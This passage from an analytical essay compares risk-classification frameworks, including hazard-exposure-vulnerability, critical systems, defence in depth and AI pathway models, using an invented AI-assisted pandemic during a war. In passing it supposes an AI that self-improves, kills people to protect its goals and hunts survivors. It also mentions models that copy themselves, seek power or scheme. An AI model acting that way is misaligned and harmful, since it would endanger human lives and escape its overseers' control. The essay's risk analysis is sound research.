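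Work on AI may also help prevent several kinds of attack. A company that monitors its models for misuse can look for people planning biological, chemical and computer attacks with much the same staff and software, while a vaccine protects against only one or a few diseases. In the invented centuries, AI plays a part in 41 catastrophes and pathogens in 20, but 30 of the 41 are losses of control, which monitoring users would not prevent. The higher total therefore does not by itself make AI the better place to intervene. For misuse, the relevant comparison is that AI safeguards might stop the 11 AI-assisted pandemics, while better hospitals and vaccines might stop any of the 20 pandemics.

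Prevention can target more than one cause. If safeguards on AI stopped half of all AI-assisted attempts to make a virus, and checks on DNA orders stopped half of the rest, only a quarter of the attempts would get through.

### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Benthall's formula, risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability, also appears in work that applies disaster studies to existential risk. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, call the hazard "what kills us" and the vulnerability "how we die". Exposure connects the two. An earthquake endangers a city only if the city is in an earthquake zone (exposure) and its buildings would collapse (vulnerability).

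In the pandemic, the virus is the hazard. People are exposed to it through travel, crowded shelters and the movement of troops and refugees. They are vulnerable because they have no immunity or vaccine and the hospitals are in ruins. AI makes the hazard more likely, while the war increases exposure and vulnerability. Someone who asked only whether this was an AI risk or a biological one could easily overlook the war. Yet once the virus has been released, a truce that let medical teams work might save more people than anything done about the AI.

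Liu and colleagues think researchers have concentrated too much on hazards that could destroy humanity by themselves. A smaller hazard can have the same result if society is fragile enough, as when a virus that doctors could have contained in peacetime gets out of control in a war. They call such slow or indirect routes to disaster "boring apocalypses", and they classify vulnerabilities by how they come about:

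- Some exist because of what humans are, such as the need for food and air.
- Others come from omission. A government that never stockpiled protective equipment is an example.
- Negligence creates vulnerabilities too, for example when all of a region's hospitals depend on one fragile power grid.
- People maintain some deliberately. Liu and colleagues mention nuclear forces that stand ready to launch on a warning, which accept a greater risk of accidental war in return for stronger deterrence.

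The distinctions are useful because the remedies differ. Officials can correct an omission by buying equipment, but a deliberate vulnerability will last until somebody changes their mind about its purpose.

Liu and colleagues admit that this breadth makes responses harder to plan and brings in the ordinary difficulties of politics. Their lists include overfishing, distrust of officials and staple crops that are too similar, and almost any social problem could be added. Some of their classifications are also surprising. For example, they classify "misaligned, 'apocalyptic' AI" as an intentional vulnerability, though most people would call it a hazard.

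A United Nations report avoids this by giving AI a category outside the formula. According to *What could go wrong?*, a post that reviews lists of catastrophes, the report started from 302 hazards and selected ten that could escalate into a global catastrophe if combined with matching vulnerabilities and exposures. The ten include deadly pandemics and international armed conflict. The report treats AI, like climate change, as a "cross-cutting" driver of risk. It would classify the AI-assisted pandemic as two hazards and a driver, which seems a fair description.

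The formula is less informative when everybody is exposed. An earthquake planner can identify which districts lie on the fault, but a physics disaster that made this part of space uninhabitable would reach everyone, and preparation would not help. Liu and colleagues accept that people can deal with such a danger only by preventing it.

A pandemic is less extreme, because even a worldwide danger affects some places more than others. *No Place to Hide* compares how different regions would withstand nuclear war, eruptions, cyberattacks, pandemics and several other disasters. It finds no place resilient to all of them. Australia does well against the widest range, but even it would need continued trade and cooperation. Several qualities that help in one disaster conflict with those that help in another. An island that closed its ports in time might keep the virus out and then run short of imported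 fuel and medicine.

Writers also define "exposure" differently. Benthall uses it to mean the value of what people could lose, which is always enormous for extinction and which nobody would want to reduce. Liu and colleagues use it to mean the contact between a hazard and a weakness, which people can reduce by, for example, stopping flights.

### Critical systems, spread and failed mitigation

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) divides a catastrophe into a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the damage around the world, and the failures that let both happen. For example, an asteroid causes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect it, its dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins food production.

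In the pandemic, the human body is the first critical system to fail. The health service, which the war has already damaged, comes next, and food and power supplies may follow as workers fall ill. The virus spreads by copying itself, and aircraft, soldiers and refugees carry it further. Avin and colleagues also count the circulation of ideas and designs as a way that harm spreads, and the virus makers got much of their knowledge from an AI system. The failures to prevent or contain the pandemic may include a supplier overlooking a suspicious order, a company releasing its AI with poor safeguards, and governments continuing to fight when they should have been cooperating against the disease.

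This method is good at finding weak points that very different dangers share. An asteroid, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war could all block sunlight, so a way to produce food without sunlight would help after any of them. Plans for keeping essential services going while people avoid one another would be useful in any severe pandemic. Avin and colleagues add that a measure with many uses isn't necessarily the best, since cost and effectiveness also matter.

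The method requires knowledge of the 45 critical systems in the classification. No single discipline covers them all, so Avin and colleagues propose that experts in many fields keep a shared database up to date.

Failures of prevention are the hardest part to classify. One pandemic of a natural pathogen might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring animal diseases, and another because the pathogen escaped from a laboratory. The two could damage the same systems and spread in the same way but would call for different policies, and each failure could be subdivided by who made which mistake. Avin and colleagues therefore tabulate only the systems and the mechanisms of spread. Omitting failures is a serious limitation for classifying an AI-assisted pandemic. AI contributes mainly by making prevention fail, so a virus made with AI looks much the same in the table as one made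 without it.

### Prevention, response and resilience

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, classify dangers by how they get past humanity's defences. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response keeps it from becoming global, and resilience allows some people to survive and recover. A danger has to get through all three layers to cause extinction, so its probability is

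p = c × g × e

where c is the chance that it causes a catastrophe at all, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe then leads to extinction.

AI and the war weaken different layers. Suppose that without either of them, a group has a 10% chance of releasing a dangerous virus this century, an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. Suppose also that AI doubles the chance of a release and the war doubles the chance that the response fails.

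| | c | g | e | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither AI nor war | 10% | 20% | 5% | 0.1% |
| AI only | 20% | 20% | 5% | 0.2% |
| War only | 10% | 40% | 5% | 0.2% |
| AI and war | 20% | 40% | 5% | 0.4% |

AI and war each add 0.1 percentage points alone, but together they add 0.3. The remaining 0.1 comes from the combination, and there is no uniquely correct way to divide it between them. This is Harth's point, and it applies even though every probability here is known exactly.

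Halving any of the three probabilities in the formula halves the chance of extinction, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend comparing relative changes instead of absolute ones when deciding what to fund. With both AI and war present, lowering c by ten percentage points would halve the risk, while lowering g by ten points would reduce it by only a quarter. The cheapest improvements in each layer tend to run out, so a large enough budget should usually go to all three. A large asteroid is an exception. It would cause worldwide damage as soon as it struck, so a better response would help little, and the money should go to deflecting asteroids and storing food.

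Each layer has its own set of labels. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify an engineered pandemic started by terrorists as a "malicious" risk by origin and a "cascading" risk by how it grows. If the virus itself reaches everyone, it is a "vector" risk, because people carry it with them. If some people survive but can't rebuild, as in the wartime pandemic, it is closer to a "capability" risk. Isolated shelters would help more against the virus, and stored tools and knowledge would help more with rebuilding.

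An AI that unexpectedly improves itself and kills people to protect its goals gets a different label at each stage. Its origin is "unseen" because its makers didn't foresee the harm. It grows by "leverage", meaning that one step increases the damage enormously. At the end it is an "agency" risk because it deliberately looks for survivors. An AI catastrophe that kills people through a virus could also appear under "AI x-risk", but a shelter that protects people from a virus might be useless against an AI that searches for shelters.

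The war is what Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call an underlying risk factor, because it weakens the defences but need not cause extinction itself. They compare this to the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aeroplanes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack at another airport had diverted extra traffic to this one, and the congestion made it impossible to keep taxiing aircraft away from those taking off. In the 2025 survey, ÓhÉigeartaigh makes the related argument that a civilisation which avoids lesser catastrophes will have more resources and better institutions to deal with threats of extinction.

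The formula is simple, but it covers only extinction, not other existential catastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also leave out interactions between the layers, though they give an example of one. Travel restrictions can slow a pandemic but may also delay research on a treatment. And "malicious" describes the people who released the virus, but for the company whose AI helped them, the same event was an accident.

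### Pathway models for AI

In recent work on AI, Chin describes each danger as a hazard that leads to an event and then a consequence. In the biological case, the hazard is a model with dangerous biological capabilities, the event is the release of a pathogen, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Unlike Benthall, Chin calls the AI the hazard, but admits that this choice is somewhat subjective. Calling the AI the hazard fits how AI developers already test what their models can do before releasing them.

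The steps show where different people could intervene. Developers can limit a model's abilities "upstream", and health authorities can limit the effects of a pandemic "downstream". For a sudden loss of control, Chin places nearly all the useful measures upstream, because little could be done once a hostile superintelligence existed. For a gradual loss of control, Chin places them mostly downstream, because the underlying hazard is AI that does many jobs well, which most people want.

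*Bench-2-CoP* (2025) takes the dangers named in the EU's code of practice and identifies the abilities and tendencies behind each. For biological and similar weapons, the main factor is knowledge of those fields. Loss of control involves more factors, including a model's ability to copy or improve itself, goals that diverge from human ones and a tendency to seek power. This helps in deciding what to test in a model, but it can't show how far a released virus would spread.

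A pathway model also covers only the routes that somebody thought of. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) praises one developer for publishing its model of how someone might make a biological or chemical weapon, but criticises it for describing only one pathway without explaining why there are no others. Chin accepts that their own pathways are incomplete too, and assigns no probabilities to them.

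The war makes the catastrophe harder to classify. Chin classifies biological misuse as a "linear" danger, with one AI and a direct route to harm. That description no longer fits once war-damaged hospitals turn a local outbreak into a global one. Chin gives war a separate pathway, under geopolitical risk, where the hazard is an unstable international situation and "any event" could be the trigger. Chin recognises that real dangers combine, but the diagrams show each one separately.

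*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) makes a distinction that could help join them. It separates pathways by which a model directly causes severe harm from "precursor" pathways, which make the harm more likely and worse by weakening the defences against it. The review is about models that a company uses internally, but the distinction fits the pandemic well. Making and releasing the virus is the direct pathway, and the war is a precursor.

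| Classification | AI system | Virus | War |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Makes the hazard likelier | Hazard | Increases exposure and vulnerability |
| Avin and colleagues | Contributes to failed prevention | Harms the body and spreads by copying itself | Damages the health system and hinders mitigation |
| Cotton-Barratt and colleagues | Weakens prevention | Must get past every layer | Weakens response and resilience |
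| Chin | Hazard | Its release is the event | Belongs to a separate pathway |

Chin's classification gives the AI the most prominent place because Chin starts with what an AI developer can change. A developer can remove a dangerous ability from a model but can't rebuild a bombed hospital. The reverse is true for a health ministry, and most of its decisions would be much the same whether or not the people who made the virus had help from an AI.
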